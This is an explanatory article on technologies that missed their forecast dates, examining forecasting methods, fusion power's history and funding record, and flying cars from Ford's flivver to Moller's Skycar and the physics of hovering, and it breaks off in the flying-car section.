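# Heralded technologies that failed to arrive when predicted

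## What counts as a technology that failed to arrive?

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict which machines, materials and techniques people will have, and when. It became an organised discipline after the Second World War. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) traces its modern form to *Toward New Horizons*, a survey that a committee under Theodore von Kármán wrote for the US Army Air Forces in 1945. Since then physicists, engineers and company heads have forecast fusion power, flying cars, supersonic airliners and machines as intelligent as people. Many of the dates they gave have passed. Some of the technologies never arrived, some arrived decades late, and others arrived but changed much less than their promoters had promised. Some researchers now expect transformative AI soon, meaning artificial intelligence that changes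 the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Some of their critics cite these earlier disappointments in reply.

Technologies are called failures for different reasons. *Invention and Innovation*, a 2023 book by the environmental scientist Vaclav Smil, sorts failed inventions into three groups. A *Nature* review quoted by Penguin Random House gives examples of each: leaded petrol and DDT, which people welcomed and later rejected; nuclear fission and supersonic flight, which were over-hyped; and controlled fusion and travel by vacuum tube, which nobody has delivered. Yet fission reactors do generate electricity, and Concorde carried paying passengers for 27 years. Fission and supersonic flight count as failures only against what people expected of them, so deciding whether a technology failed to arrive requires first checking exactly what was predicted.

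### What a forecast contains

A deadline forecast is a claim that a stated capability will exist by a stated date. To check one, a reader needs to know the capability, the deadline, how confident the forecaster was, and any conditions the claim depended on.

The definition of a predicted technology can change before it arrives. On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a table of dated predictions, which he has marked every year since. In his July 2026 review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he describes two terms whose meanings have changed. "Flying car" used to mean a vehicle that drives on roads and also flies, but companies now use it for electric multi-rotor aircraft without wheels. "Driverless taxi" used to mean a car that needed no human help, but it now includes the cars of Waymo, the leading American operator, whose remote staff can send them commands.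 A forecast of driverless taxis by 2025 was therefore correct only under the looser definition.

Deadline forecasts come in two forms. A forecast of "by 2028" fails if the technology is late. A forecast of "no earlier than 2028", the form Brooks mostly uses, is correct even if the technology never appears. He gave that date for a robot that could help old people get out of bed, wash and use the toilet. He now counts the prediction as correct but calls himself far too optimistic, because he had assumed that research funders would respond to the coming shortage of care workers and they did not. If he had written that assumption down, he would have made a conditional forecast, which applies only if something else happens, such as funding reaching a certain level. When a written condition isn't met, a missed date is weak evidence against the forecaster's engineering judgement. A condition that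 was never written down is easy to use as an excuse afterwards.

A forecaster's stated confidence also matters. Someone who gave flying cars a 30 percent chance of arriving by 2020 made no obvious mistake, but someone who gave them a 95 percent chance did badly. If a forecaster wrote only that flying cars "will" exist, readers have to guess how confident the forecaster was.

### From the laboratory to ordinary life

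A new technology has roughly five stages between the idea and a changed society. The first is proof of principle, when researchers show in a laboratory that the effect occurs. The second is a demonstration, in which a complete device does the job under something like real conditions. The third is a saleable product, which people can buy or use outside the laboratory. From here on, "arrival" means reaching this third stage. The fourth is wide use, which follows if enough people adopt the product. The fifth is transformation, the wide economic or social change that promoters said would follow arrival.

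Suppose someone forecasts in 2025 that household robots will do the chores by 2035, and events then unfold as in this invented history.

| Stage | What happens | Year | Verdict on "by 2035" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of principle | A laboratory arm folds laundry on a bench | 2026 | Correct |
| Demonstration | A robot tidies a stranger's cluttered home | 2031 | Correct |
| Saleable product (arrival) | A firm sells one for the price of a sports car | 2034 | Correct, by a year |
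| Wide use | One home in five has one | 2049 | Missed by 14 years |
| Transformation | Housework largely disappears as a human task | 2070 | Missed by 35 years |

If a prediction doesn't specify which stage counts as arrival, a promoter and a critic could agree on every fact in 2035 and both claim to have been right. Brooks avoided this problem in 2018 by dating the stages separately. For a robot that can find its way around almost any American home, he predicted a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. In July 2026 he wrote that no laboratory had yet shown the capability, and that the "homes" in promotional films were sets with wide, clear walkways.

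Even with the stages separated, someone has to decide where each begins. Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take*, found published thresholds for widespread use ranging from 1 to 50 percent of the market. They chose 20 percent of the peak number in use (or, for power stations, of peak installed capacity) and counted from the first laboratory prototype. The 13 successful technologies they measured took a median of 32 years to go from invention to wide use. The liquid-crystal television was the quickest, at 20 years, and the car was the slowest, at 69. By this measure, the car reached wide use in the United States in 1954, a generation after Ford stopped making the Model T, which suggests how much the threshold matters. The starting point is equally open to choice: the team dates solar power from the silicon cell that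 Bell Laboratories made in 1954, although physicists had established the photovoltaic effect in selenium in the late 1870s. Gross and colleagues suspect that academics disagree over whether energy transitions are fast or slow partly because they have no agreed threshold.

Forecasters also mistake one stage for another. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, an essay of August 2026, argues that this produces many of the worst predictions. He estimates that a new research idea needs ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically needs another twenty or more to spread, and hardware takes longer. Reshaping the economy has taken over fifty years of continuous large-scale deployment. But once a laboratory method works, improvements may come every six months, and onlookers assume the whole process moves that fast. Brooks bases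 his durations on chosen examples, such as electrification and container shipping, rather than a count, so they are better read as orders of magnitude, though his argument about confusing the stages does not depend on them.

### Five outcomes

A forecast with a deadline that has not simply come true falls into one of five categories. In a slip, the date passes while progress continues, as with fusion power. In a stall, progress towards arrival or wide use stops for a long time, as with the flying car. In a refutation, researchers find that the claimed effect does not exist, as with cold fusion, the reported production of nuclear energy in a jar at room temperature. A technology may also arrive without transforming much, as the supersonic airliner did. Finally, a forecast is pending if its date is still in the future, as with most forecasts of transformative AI.

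Slips and stalls are hard to tell apart at the time, because the difference is whether work is progressing, and the people best placed to judge that usually have a stake in the answer. A stall can also end. Brooks traces artificial neural networks, the basis of today's AI, from a first mathematical model in 1943 to their success at labelling images in 2012, and notes that people declared the idea dead many times along the way. Even the bankruptcy of every company in a field does not close a case. Only a refutation does, because it concerns the effect itself.

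### Three ways to doubt

A "not by then" skeptic denies only that a technology will arrive by the forecast date, and can be right even if it arrives a year later. A "never" skeptic holds that the technology is impossible or will never be practical, a view that arrival would disprove but no missed date can prove. Brooks's label "not in my lifetime" sounds like "never", but he defines it as "not before 2050", which makes it a "not by then" claim with a distant date. He has already marked his prediction about the Hyperloop, a scheme for moving passengers through low-pressure tubes, as settled because the last company has closed, more than two decades before his definition strictly allows.

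A third kind of skeptic accepts that the technology will arrive but questions what effects it will have. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold this view of AI in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They divide the path to social effects into four steps: developers create a capability, companies build products on it, individuals learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each step limits how fast the effects can arrive, and better technology does not remove the limits at the later steps. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century equipment, despite the evident drawbacks of keeping it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so they were puzzled when readers became more receptive to their thesis after the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025.

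Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence that AI capabilities can advance without the expected social effects is "What 2026 looks like", a scenario the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. They say it was eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about the social consequences, as Kokotajlo himself conceded. One scenario is weak evidence, but it is a rare case of someone forecasting both in a way that lets others check each separately. Narayanan and Kapoor's own forecasts are harder to check, because they told critics that 2027 would look much like 2025 but decline to describe 2035 or 2045.

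### Starting points and scores

Much of the argument over failed technologies concerns what to believe before examining the details. A status-quo prior, the starting assumption that things will stay as they are, corrects the common error of giving an event even odds just because someone has asked about it. *Raising the forecasting waterline (part 1)*, a guide for amateur forecasters, gives the example of whether Marine Le Pen would drop out of the 2012 French presidential race before a certain date. Candidates who have gone to the trouble of running seldom withdraw, so the sensible starting estimate was well below 50 percent, even though news coverage made her withdrawal easy to imagine.

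The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described the weakness of this habit in a 2022 essay on Astral Codex Ten. He imagines a futurist who denies that any new invention will change anything. The futurist outscores every rival, yet Alexander writes that a rock with "nothing ever changes" carved on it could do the job. He also imagines a volcano with a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting in any year. An adviser who always predicts no eruption will be right 99.9 percent of the time, but over 500 years the chance of at least one eruption is about 39 percent (1 − 0.999^500). A status-quo prior that works well for next year is therefore a poor guide to the next half-century. Alexander also warns that if ten experts all privately follow the rock's rule, their agreement adds no information beyond the rule itself, so a listener who grows more certain with each expert is making a mistake.

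Similar cases are a better starting point. A reference class is the set of past cases someone compares a new one with, and a base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that set. Beck notes in *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate* that forecasters often use "base rate", "reference class" and "prior" interchangeably, which is a good reason to distinguish them.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned the value of base rates while working on a textbook. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he recalls a team in 1970s Israel that was writing a school course on judgement and decision making. After a year's work, the members privately estimated how much longer they needed, and all the answers were between one and a half and two and a half years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, about similar teams at the same point. Fox, whose own estimate had been as hopeful as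 the others, replied that about 40 percent had never finished and that none of the rest had taken less than seven years. The team carried on anyway, but the book took eight more years and no school ever used it. Kahneman calls the close match with Fox's figure a fluke. He argues for using base rates because the record of comparable projects includes the illnesses, quarrels and delays that no plan foresees.

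The forecast then depends on which cases are comparable. The household robot could belong with washing machines, industrial robots, self-driving cars or the famous technological flops, and each set would give a different answer. *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, a chapter from a forecasting course, warns that a forecaster who makes enough arbitrary choices can reach almost any number. In an interview that Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) reproduces, Kahneman recommended trying more than one class. If the results agree, the forecast is probably about right. Otherwise, the forecaster has more thinking to do.

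Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events an 80 percent chance, about 80 percent of them occur. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful, which can be seen using the Brier score, the average squared distance between forecasts and outcomes, where lower is better. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) compares two perfectly calibrated people. One is 80 percent confident each time and right 80 percent of the time, for a score of 0.32. The other, who knows more, is 93 percent confident and right 93 percent of the time, for a score of about 0.13. Someone who made one bold prediction about fusion in 1955 can't be assessed this way, because calibration can only be measured over many forecasts.

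### The selection problem

Smil's examples cannot be used to estimate how often forecasts of new technologies fail, because he chose them for having failed. A failure rate is the number of failed forecasts divided by the number of all forecasts, and a list of failures supplies only part of the numerator. Forty well-known failures might come from 50 forecasts, a rate of 80 percent, or from 1,000, a rate of 4 percent. The forecasts that came true are missing because people rarely find them funny or instructive once the technology is ordinary.

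Studies of successful technologies have the opposite fault. Gross and colleagues deliberately left out failed technologies, partly because good data were easier to find for successful ones. Their median of 32 years therefore covers only technologies that succeeded, and doesn't show how many others never reached wide use.

Neither kind of list includes technologies and effects that nobody forecast. These don't belong in the failure rate of forecasts, but they matter a great deal for judging the status-quo prior. A skeptic who expects no change gets credit for every failed forecast but loses none when a change nobody predicted occurs, unless somebody counts those changes too. AI as Normal Technology gives a recent example of each. Observers widely predicted that AI would soon manipulate elections, which had not happened as of September 2025, while hardly anyone foresaw how many people would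 take up AI companions.

A usable rate requires a list of cases chosen without regard to how they ended. Fox's informal survey came close because he took teams at a comparable stage and counted both those that gave up and those that finished, but he relied on memory. Brooks's table also comes close because he fixed the entries in 2018 and has reported his errors along with his successes, though he chose the entries and judges the outcomes himself.

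## Why has fusion power stayed decades away?

Fusion is the joining of light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, the process that powers the stars. American, British and Soviet physicists began secret work on fusion reactors in the early 1950s, but no fusion reactor has yet supplied electricity to a grid. Tokamaks, the ring-shaped magnetic machines that lead the field, have nonetheless improved greatly. Rowberg's history for the US Congress, *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (2000), reports that the fusion power they produced had risen nearly a trillion-fold in thirty years.

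### What a reactor has to achieve

Nuclei carry positive charge and repel one another, so they fuse only when they collide at great speed. The fuel must therefore be extremely hot, which turns it into a plasma, a gas whose atoms have lost their electrons. The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. It needs about 100 million degrees, according to the US Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). The alternative fuels need at least five times that.

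The plasma must also be dense enough for nuclei to collide often and keep its heat long enough for the reactions to release at least as much energy as the heating used. Physicists measure how well it keeps heat by the energy confinement time, roughly how long the plasma would take to cool if the heating stopped. Density multiplied by confinement time has to exceed a threshold, the Lawson criterion, which depends on the fuel and its temperature. For one design with about 200 trillion particles per cubic centimetre, around a hundred-thousandth of the density of air, ERDA's planners expected to need a confinement time of about one second. Tokamaks are designed to reach the threshold by holding a very thin plasma in a magnetic field for seconds, while laser machines crush a pellet of fuel to enormous density and the burn lasts less than a billionth of a second.

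Energy gain, written Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel to heat it. Physicists call Q = 1 scientific breakeven. In deuterium–tritium fuel, charged particles carry about a fifth of the fusion energy and can heat the plasma, while neutrons carry the rest away. The plasma's self-heating is therefore Q/5 times the outside heating. It supplies a sixth of all the heat at Q = 1, half at Q = 5 and two thirds at Q = 10. In a magnetic machine, ignition is the point at which self-heating alone keeps the plasma hot. Operators can then switch off the outside heating, and Q becomes infinite.

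Net energy gain is much easier to reach in the fuel than in the whole plant. Suppose, with invented but plausible efficiencies, that a plant delivers 50 megawatts of heat to its plasma and runs at Q = 10, so fusion adds 500 megawatts. Turbines turn 40 percent of the total into 220 megawatts of electricity. If the heating system is also 40 percent efficient, it draws 125 megawatts, which leaves 95 to run the magnets and pumps and to sell. At Q = 1, the same plant would generate only 40 megawatts and still draw 125. It would break even at a Q of about 5.25, not counting the power for magnets and pumps, which fits Rowberg's requirement of more than 10 for an operating reactor. Even a plant with surplus electricity can't sell it commercially unless it can run for long periods at a price utilities will pay.

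### The forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s

In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that someone would find a method of releasing fusion energy under control within two decades. He was predicting a method, not a power station, so the fair test is something like a proof of principle. Even by that standard he was far too early, because no controlled experiment reached a Q above 1 until 2022. Richard Post, a fusion physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, reported a bolder prediction in a 1956 review article. Many American physicists in the field firmly believed that they would master all the scientific and technological problems, perhaps in the next few years.

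*Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) describes how plasma turned out to be much harder to hold in a magnetic field than scientists had hoped. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened their secret fusion programmes to one another. Progress was slow until the late 1960s, when Soviet researchers announced much better confinement in a device called the tokamak, and other countries rushed to copy it.

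American officials kept setting target dates, which Rowberg found in congressional committee reports. In 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission, then in charge of the programme, aimed to show within ten or eleven years that fusion was feasible. In 1971 it gave 1980 as the target, if funding was adequate. In 1974 it moved its estimate for a demonstration power reactor from the mid-1990s to the late 1990s. It gave no full account of the cost of meeting any of these dates.

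### The 1976 plan

ERDA, which took over the programme from the Commission, gave that account in July 1976. Its planners described five funding paths, which they called Logics, and estimated when each would lead to a demonstration reactor, a plant that industry could readily follow with commercial ones.

| Path | Funding | Cost from 1978 to the demonstration reactor (billions of 1978 dollars) | Demonstration reactor |
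|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Research at an arbitrary level | Not costed | Possibly never |
| Logic II | Moderate growth, new projects wait for money | 16.2 | Early 21st century |
| Logic III | "Aggressive", ample but limited | 15.5 | 1998 |
| Logic IV | "Accelerated", many problems tackled at once | 14.8 | Early to mid-1990s |
| Logic V | "Maximum effective effort" | 20.1 | Around 1990 |

The slow path costs more than Logic III or IV because it has to fund laboratories for more years. Only a crash effort reverses the saving from finishing sooner, because it builds more machines in parallel.

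Under Logic III, the plan ERDA worked out in most detail, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton would begin operating in mid-1981 and a larger test machine would follow in the mid-1980s. An experimental reactor with a net output of electricity would come in the early 1990s, and the demonstration reactor would start in 1998. These dates depended on technical results as well as funding. In 1979, reviewers would rate the physics and engineering of tokamaks good, fair or poor, and a decision to wait for more evidence could push the demonstration reactor to 2004. If a different kind of magnetic machine proved better, the demonstration reactor might not start until 2007. Few famous technological predictions state their conditions in writing, as this one did.

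Congress seemed to accept the bargain when it passed the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980, which set 2000 as the date for a demonstration reactor and called for what Dean describes as a "$20 billion, 20-year" effort. But the energy crisis was ending, and Congress never appropriated the money the Act authorised. Rowberg lists every annual appropriation and gives figures for converting them to 1978 dollars.

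| Fiscal year | Needed under Logic III (millions of 1978 dollars) | Appropriated (millions of 1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 410 | 325 |
| 1982 | 755 | 322 |
| 1986 | 794 | 231 |
| 1990 | 746 | 173 |
| 1995 | 1,041 | 168 |
| 1998 | 654 | 99 |

From 1978 to 1998, appropriations totalled about $4.5 billion in 1978 dollars, or 29 percent of what Logic III required. They slightly exceeded the budget for the slower Logic II in the first two years, but fell below it from 1980. By the late 1990s Congress had told the programme to expect flat budgets and concentrate on science, and the Department of Energy, ERDA's successor, no longer had a target date. This resembled ERDA's description of Logic I, the path on which a practical reactor might never be built.

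### Was it only the money?

Supporters of fusion often cite the 1976 plan to argue that the technology is late because governments refused to fund it. The planners do deserve much less blame for the missed 1998 date, since the programme received $4.5 billion of the $15.5 billion that the date depended on.

The same thing happened in 1990. An advisory committee to the Department of Energy recommended 2025 as the date for a demonstration plant, assuming that the budget would rise from $318 million to $620 million by 1996 and that a new machine, the Compact Ignition Tokamak, would be built in the early 1990s. Congress provided $244 million for 1996, and the machine was never built. Dean thinks that with it, magnetic fusion would probably have reached ignition by 2004. He has a stake in this view because he chaired the task force behind the 1976 plan, but nobody can disprove it.

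The record of the machines that were funded is evidence against the further claim that the money would have produced a reactor by 1998. TFTR is the fairest test. Congress approved it and engineers built it, and in the early 1980s fusion researchers were optimistic that it would reach breakeven. It produced over 10 million watts of fusion power in the mid-1990s but reached a Q of only about 0.3. The best value from any of the large tokamaks of that generation was about 0.6, according to Rowberg. Dean's description of the same results as "approximating" breakeven is generous.

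Fusion has been delayed partly because tokamak plasmas lose heat faster the harder they are heated, an effect ERDA's planners had half expected. In 1976 the nuclei in a typical tokamak plasma reached between 6 and 17 million degrees, while a reactor needed about 116 million, and heating beams delivered 0.3 megawatts where a reactor might need 100. The planners warned that theory predicted a significant change in how plasma loses energy at higher temperatures, and that they needed larger experiments to find the scaling laws. Researchers observed the faster heat loss in the early 1980s. In 1982 German physicists discovered a state in which plasma holds heat better, now known as H-mode, and later designs rely on it. More money might have brought these discoveries forward by a few years, but it couldn't have removed the effect, and a programme committed to building its next machine by the mid-1980s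 could have fixed the design too early.

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser machine at Livermore, is a second example of a fusion machine that received its funding. The weapons side of the Department of Energy paid for it, so it escaped the cuts to the magnetic programme. Dean reported in 2004 that the laboratory aimed to ignite a fuel pellet around 2010. The laboratory completed the laser in 2009 but did not get more fusion energy out of a pellet than the laser had delivered to it until December 2022.

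American budgets also cover only part of the world's work on fusion. ERDA estimated in 1976 that the United States accounted for about a third of it, and by 2000 the European and Japanese programmes were each running tokamaks that had cost more than a billion dollars. Those programmes didn't produce a reactor either, but neither paid for the whole sequence of machines in the American plan. Their experience therefore weakens the argument that a lack of money delayed fusion, but doesn't settle it.

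Lack of money explains more of the delay in engineering than in other areas, because it left many engineering questions untested. The 1976 plan included a $500 million reactor for testing materials and components, which the United States never built. The materials around a fusion plasma have to survive heat and fast neutrons, which damage them and make them radioactive. A commercial plant must also make its own tritium, which is very rare in nature, by exposing lithium to those neutrons. According to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026), researchers have so far bred tritium only under laboratory conditions. Mohamed Abdou, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, warned in the same article that one failure inside the plasma chamber could shut a plant for months of repairs. Rowberg expected the engineering to be about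 as hard as the physics. If he was right, underfunding held back decades of work on problems that researchers still have to solve, and full funding would probably have produced a demonstration reactor before now but after 1998.

### Is it always thirty years away?

The plasma physicist Peter Turchi, after sixty years in the field, recalled in *Fusion power's future* (2022) that the promised wait for fusion always equalled the time already spent on research: ten years after the first decade, twenty after the second and thirty after the third. He was relying on memory, not a count. He blames the delays on the difficulty of learning by repeatedly building and testing. People used to joke about electric rocket engines in the same way, but hundreds of spacecraft now use them because engineers could build a small engine, test it and quickly build another. A useful fusion experiment may be too big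 and expensive for that approach.

For *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) searched the literature for phrases such as "years away" and collected 45 statements from works published between 1986 and 2022. Each statement implied a wait for either the first plant supplying the grid or the first commercial plant. They estimated that the predicted wait was 19.3 years three decades before the study, 28.3 years two decades before, 27.8 years one decade before and 17.8 years at the time of writing. On these estimates, the wait has been shrinking since the 2000s, contrary to the joke that it never changes.

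The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. Takeda and colleagues fitted straight lines to the two sets of statements, and neither slope differs significantly from zero (p = 0.21 and 0.17). They also swapped the slopes in one sentence of their discussion, which gives the steeper decline (0.43 years per year) to the first grid plant and the gentler one (0.25) to the commercial plant. In their regression table and the next sentence of the discussion, the steeper decline belongs to the commercial plant.

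The curved fits are statistically significant, and the four headline numbers lie on the curve for a first grid plant. But the figure of 19.3 years depends heavily on a 1989 remark that fusion energy "was 10 or 20 years away", the only statement about such a plant from before 2000.

A larger problem is that many of the 45 statements aren't forecasts. About a dozen are repetitions of the joke, which Takeda and colleagues counted as estimates because they reasoned that an author who quotes a number probably shares the sentiment. They recorded a 50-year forecast from a book that mentioned the notion that fusion is always 50 years away to dispel it. Another entry is Takeda's own earlier mention of the "longstanding quip". The number in the joke has also fallen, from 50 years in the entries from 1996 to 2011 to 40 in those from 2014 and 2015 and 30 in those from 2018 onwards. Some of the apparent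 return of confidence is therefore a change in how people tell the joke.

A better study would use only dated forecasts by people who had made an estimate, and would record the conditions attached. The official American dates are a small sample of such forecasts. In 1976 the demonstration reactor was 22 years away on the reference path. In 1984 the Department of Energy told Congress that practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years away, and in 1990 its advisers put a demonstration plant 35 years away. These estimates are for different milestones under different budgets, but they lengthened as funding shrank. That pattern does not fit either a constant thirty years or Turchi's rule very well.

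### Where fusion stands in late 2026

In December 2022, NIF ran the first controlled fusion experiment with a gain above 1, which settled an old question of physics but brought a power station only a little closer. The laser delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and the fuel released 3.15, so Q was about 1.5. The 192 lasers consumed about 422 megajoules of electricity according to TechSpot, or about 300 according to Livermore officials at the time. Either way, the fusion energy was around 1 percent of the electricity used, and NIF converted none of it back into electricity. NIF's purpose is weapons research, and its lasers were not designed for efficiency.

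ITER, the international tokamak under construction in southern France, is designed to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a Q of 10, but it will not generate electricity. When the partners signed their agreement in 2006, they expected a first plasma in 2016, and they later moved it to 2025. In 2024, ITER's managers announced a new schedule, with research operation beginning in 2034 and experiments with deuterium and tritium in 2039. Governments had agreed to pay for ITER, so a shortage of research money doesn't fully explain this delay either.

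Private companies hope to overtake it with smaller machines. The best funded is Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an offshoot of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose tokamak SPARC uses a newer kind of superconducting magnet. A stronger magnetic field can confine the same plasma in less space, which lowers the cost of each attempt, addressing Turchi's complaint. Shankland (2026), the company's head of content, writes in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* that SPARC is designed for a Q above 10, that engineers have tested 13 of its main magnets with consistent results, and that operation will start "in coming months".

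SPARC is also late, though by years rather than decades. In 2021, Commonwealth Fusion Systems proposed to build it by the mid-2020s (Physics Today, *Academies urge public–private effort to build a pilot fusion-power plant*, 2021). In January 2026 the company's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, told Fortune (2026) that SPARC would produce its first plasma in 2027. By August it was about 80 percent complete, he told Trabish (*Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*, 2026). The first plasma is only a trial run, and the company will raise the power in steps before it tries for Q above 1. If SPARC succeeds, it will show gain in the fuel, as NIF did, but in a type of machine that could run a power plant. The company plans to start building such a plant in 2027 and to generate power in the early 2030s, Gardner reported for Reuters in April, so construction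 may begin before SPARC has shown that the physics works.

Helion Energy, based in Washington state, made the boldest promise when it agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity by 2028. As late as December 2025, the company was promising on its website at least 50 megawatts after a ramp-up period. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, found that Helion had since removed its prediction that the plant would be producing electricity by 2028. The company now promises only "initial operations" that year, without defining them. One of Helion's directors told a conference that there was no chance of the full 50 megawatts in 2028, and full power will not come before 2029 or 2030.

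Helion has similarly changed its goal for Polaris, an earlier prototype. It first expected Polaris to demonstrate net electricity, more than the machine consumes, as soon as 2024. It now speaks of "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which any measurable amount would satisfy. Helion explains that the industry had no clear definition of net electricity, although other developers seem to use the term without difficulty. A reader who checks only whether Helion "started operations" in 2028 could easily mark the forecast correct.

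Two physicists questioned Helion's reactor design in papers published in 2026. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a reactor like Helion's Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. Helion's approach also requires the fuel's nuclei to stay much hotter than its electrons, and Karl Lackner found that they probably won't in a power plant. Helion replies that it can recover electrical energy far more efficiently than past machines did and can finish each pulse before the nuclei cool. Helion shares less of its research than its competitors do, so outsiders have little data to check these claims against, and it is up to Helion to support them by publishing results from Polaris.

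Money is less scarce than it was. Fusion start-ups raised $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and total investment exceeds $9.7 billion, according to a Fusion Industry Association count cited in E&E News' *Fusion cash is everywhere. Is a breakthrough coming?* For comparison, Logic III's $15.5 billion would be about $38 billion in 2000 dollars, and more today. The private money is also spread over more than 50 companies with different designs, more than 30 of which expect pilot plants in the early 2030s.

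Steven Cowley, director of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, accepts much of this optimism but distinguishes a pilot plant from a commercial reactor, which the companies tend to treat as one milestone. According to TechSpot, he told the Financial Times he is confident that a pilot plant could produce more electricity than it consumes by the late 2030s. A 2021 US National Academies report, as summarised by MIT, similarly set out a path to a pilot plant between 2035 and 2040. But Cowley expects the early plants to need about ten years of testing, and a commercial reactor to arrive around mid-century. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, gives one reason for the gap. He expects the machines of the next decade to produce substantial power in bursts of perhaps 20 seconds at most, which no grid operator would buy.

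Cowley's dates put net electricity 11 to 13 years away and a commercial plant roughly 24 years away. In 1976, ERDA's planners expected net electricity in about 15 years and a demonstration reactor in 22, assuming funding that never came.

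## Why did flying cars never become ordinary transport?

In 1950, American aviation authorities approved a car that could fly, but hardly anyone bought it. Unlike fusion power, which still lacks a practical reactor, flying cars had a working machine, so physics alone can't explain why they never came into wide use.

### From Ford's flivver to Moller's Skycar

Popular Science's *Looking back at Henry Ford's Flivver* (2001) recalls the magazine's November 1926 headline "Experts Say We'll All Fly Our Own Machines Soon". The story included a photograph of Henry Ford with his "sky flivver", a 350-pound single-seat aeroplane that he never put into production. According to Popular Science, Ford is "reputed" to have predicted in 1940 that a combined aeroplane and motor car was coming, adding "You may smile. But it will come." Mental Floss' *Henry Ford's Attempt to Make Us All Pilots* repeats the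 prediction as fact.

Ford didn't say when the machine would arrive or how many people would own it. Taken literally, his prediction came true within ten years.

Robert Fulton, who had made his money from wartime flight simulators, designed the Airphibian, an aluminium car that could fly once its owner attached wings, a tail and a propeller. A journalist promised in 1947 that its pilot would never again have to beg a lift from the airport into town, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *The Automobile Gets Wings* (2022). In 1950 the Airphibian became the first such vehicle to receive official approval, and the museum text on Google Arts & Culture calls it a technical success. But Fulton built only eight, according to The Saturday Evening Post, or four, according to other accounts.

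Moulton Taylor's Aerocar, which won approval in 1956, towed its folded wings behind it on the road. Taylor built six. A manufacturer offered to mass-produce the Aerocar if Taylor could collect 500 orders, but he found only about half that many buyers. Ford looked at the design in 1970, according to *Henry Ford’s Vision of a Flying Car Future* (2016), a blog post by the flying car developer Samson Sky, but no production followed.

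Paul Moller, a Californian professor and inventor, told investors that his company would sell 10,000 Skycars by the end of 2002. Each would fly at more than 400 miles per hour and cost about as much as a luxury car. In a complaint of February 2003, the SEC, the American securities regulator, alleged that Moller had never sold one. About 40 years of development had produced a prototype that could hover some fifteen feet above the ground. Moller had raised about $5.1 million from more than 500 investors by selling unregistered shares.

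The SEC filed the case as an already settled action (*Moller International, Inc., and Paul S. Moller*, 2003), so no court tested the allegations. Moller paid a $50,000 fine and accepted a permanent injunction, according to AVweb. In 2012 his company was promoting two new Skycars, but customers could get only a brochure. Moller's forecast had the clearest number and date of any in this history, but he made it to sell shares, so it is poor evidence of what independent engineers expected.

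### Why a good car makes a bad aircraft

A car needs strong wheels, suspension, bumpers and a body that protects people in a crash, all of which are dead weight in the air. An aircraft needs a long wing, which won't fit in a traffic lane. The Airphibian was worse at driving than an ordinary car and worse at flying than an ordinary aircraft. Gizmodo's *It's a Car! It's a Plane! It's the 1952 Fulton Airphibian!* reports that it reached 55 miles per hour on the road and a "sluggish" 110 in the air, and attributes its poor flying to the weight of the car parts.

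The driver of Fulton's Airphibian left the wing, tail and propeller at the airport and had to return there to fly home. The Airphibian saved its owner only from finding a taxi or hire car, which seems a small benefit for such a complicated machine. Taylor's trailer avoided the return trip, but the driver had to tow the wings through town. Both vehicles still needed a runway at each end of the flight.

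### The power needed to hover

A machine that takes off vertically needs no runway, which is why Moller and today's air-taxi companies chose that approach. Its drawback is the power required. A rotor holds a machine up by pushing air down, and the upward force equals the mass of air moved each second multiplied by the speed the air gains. If air passes through the rotor at speed v, it eventually reaches 2v in the wake below. For air of density ρ and a rotor of area A, the force is therefore ρAv × 2v, or 2ρAv². In a hover this force equals the machine's weight W, so v = √(W / 2ρA). The power needed is the weight multiplied by v:

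P = W^1.5 / √(2ρA)

A 1,000-kilogram machine weighs about 9,810 newtons, and air at sea level has a density of about 1.225 kilograms per cubic metre. If the machine hovers with 10 square metres of rotor, air passes through the rotor at 20 metres per second, and the theoretical minimum power is about 196 kilowatts. Real rotors waste some of their power, so a more realistic figure is about 280 kilowatts.

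Assuming typical air drag and tyre resistance, a car of the same mass needs only about 11 kilowatts at the wheels to cruise at 100 kilometres per hour, because the road supports its weight without using any power. The hovering machine needs at least 17 times as much power to stay in one place.

A larger rotor reduces the power, as these results for the same 1,000-kilogram machine show.

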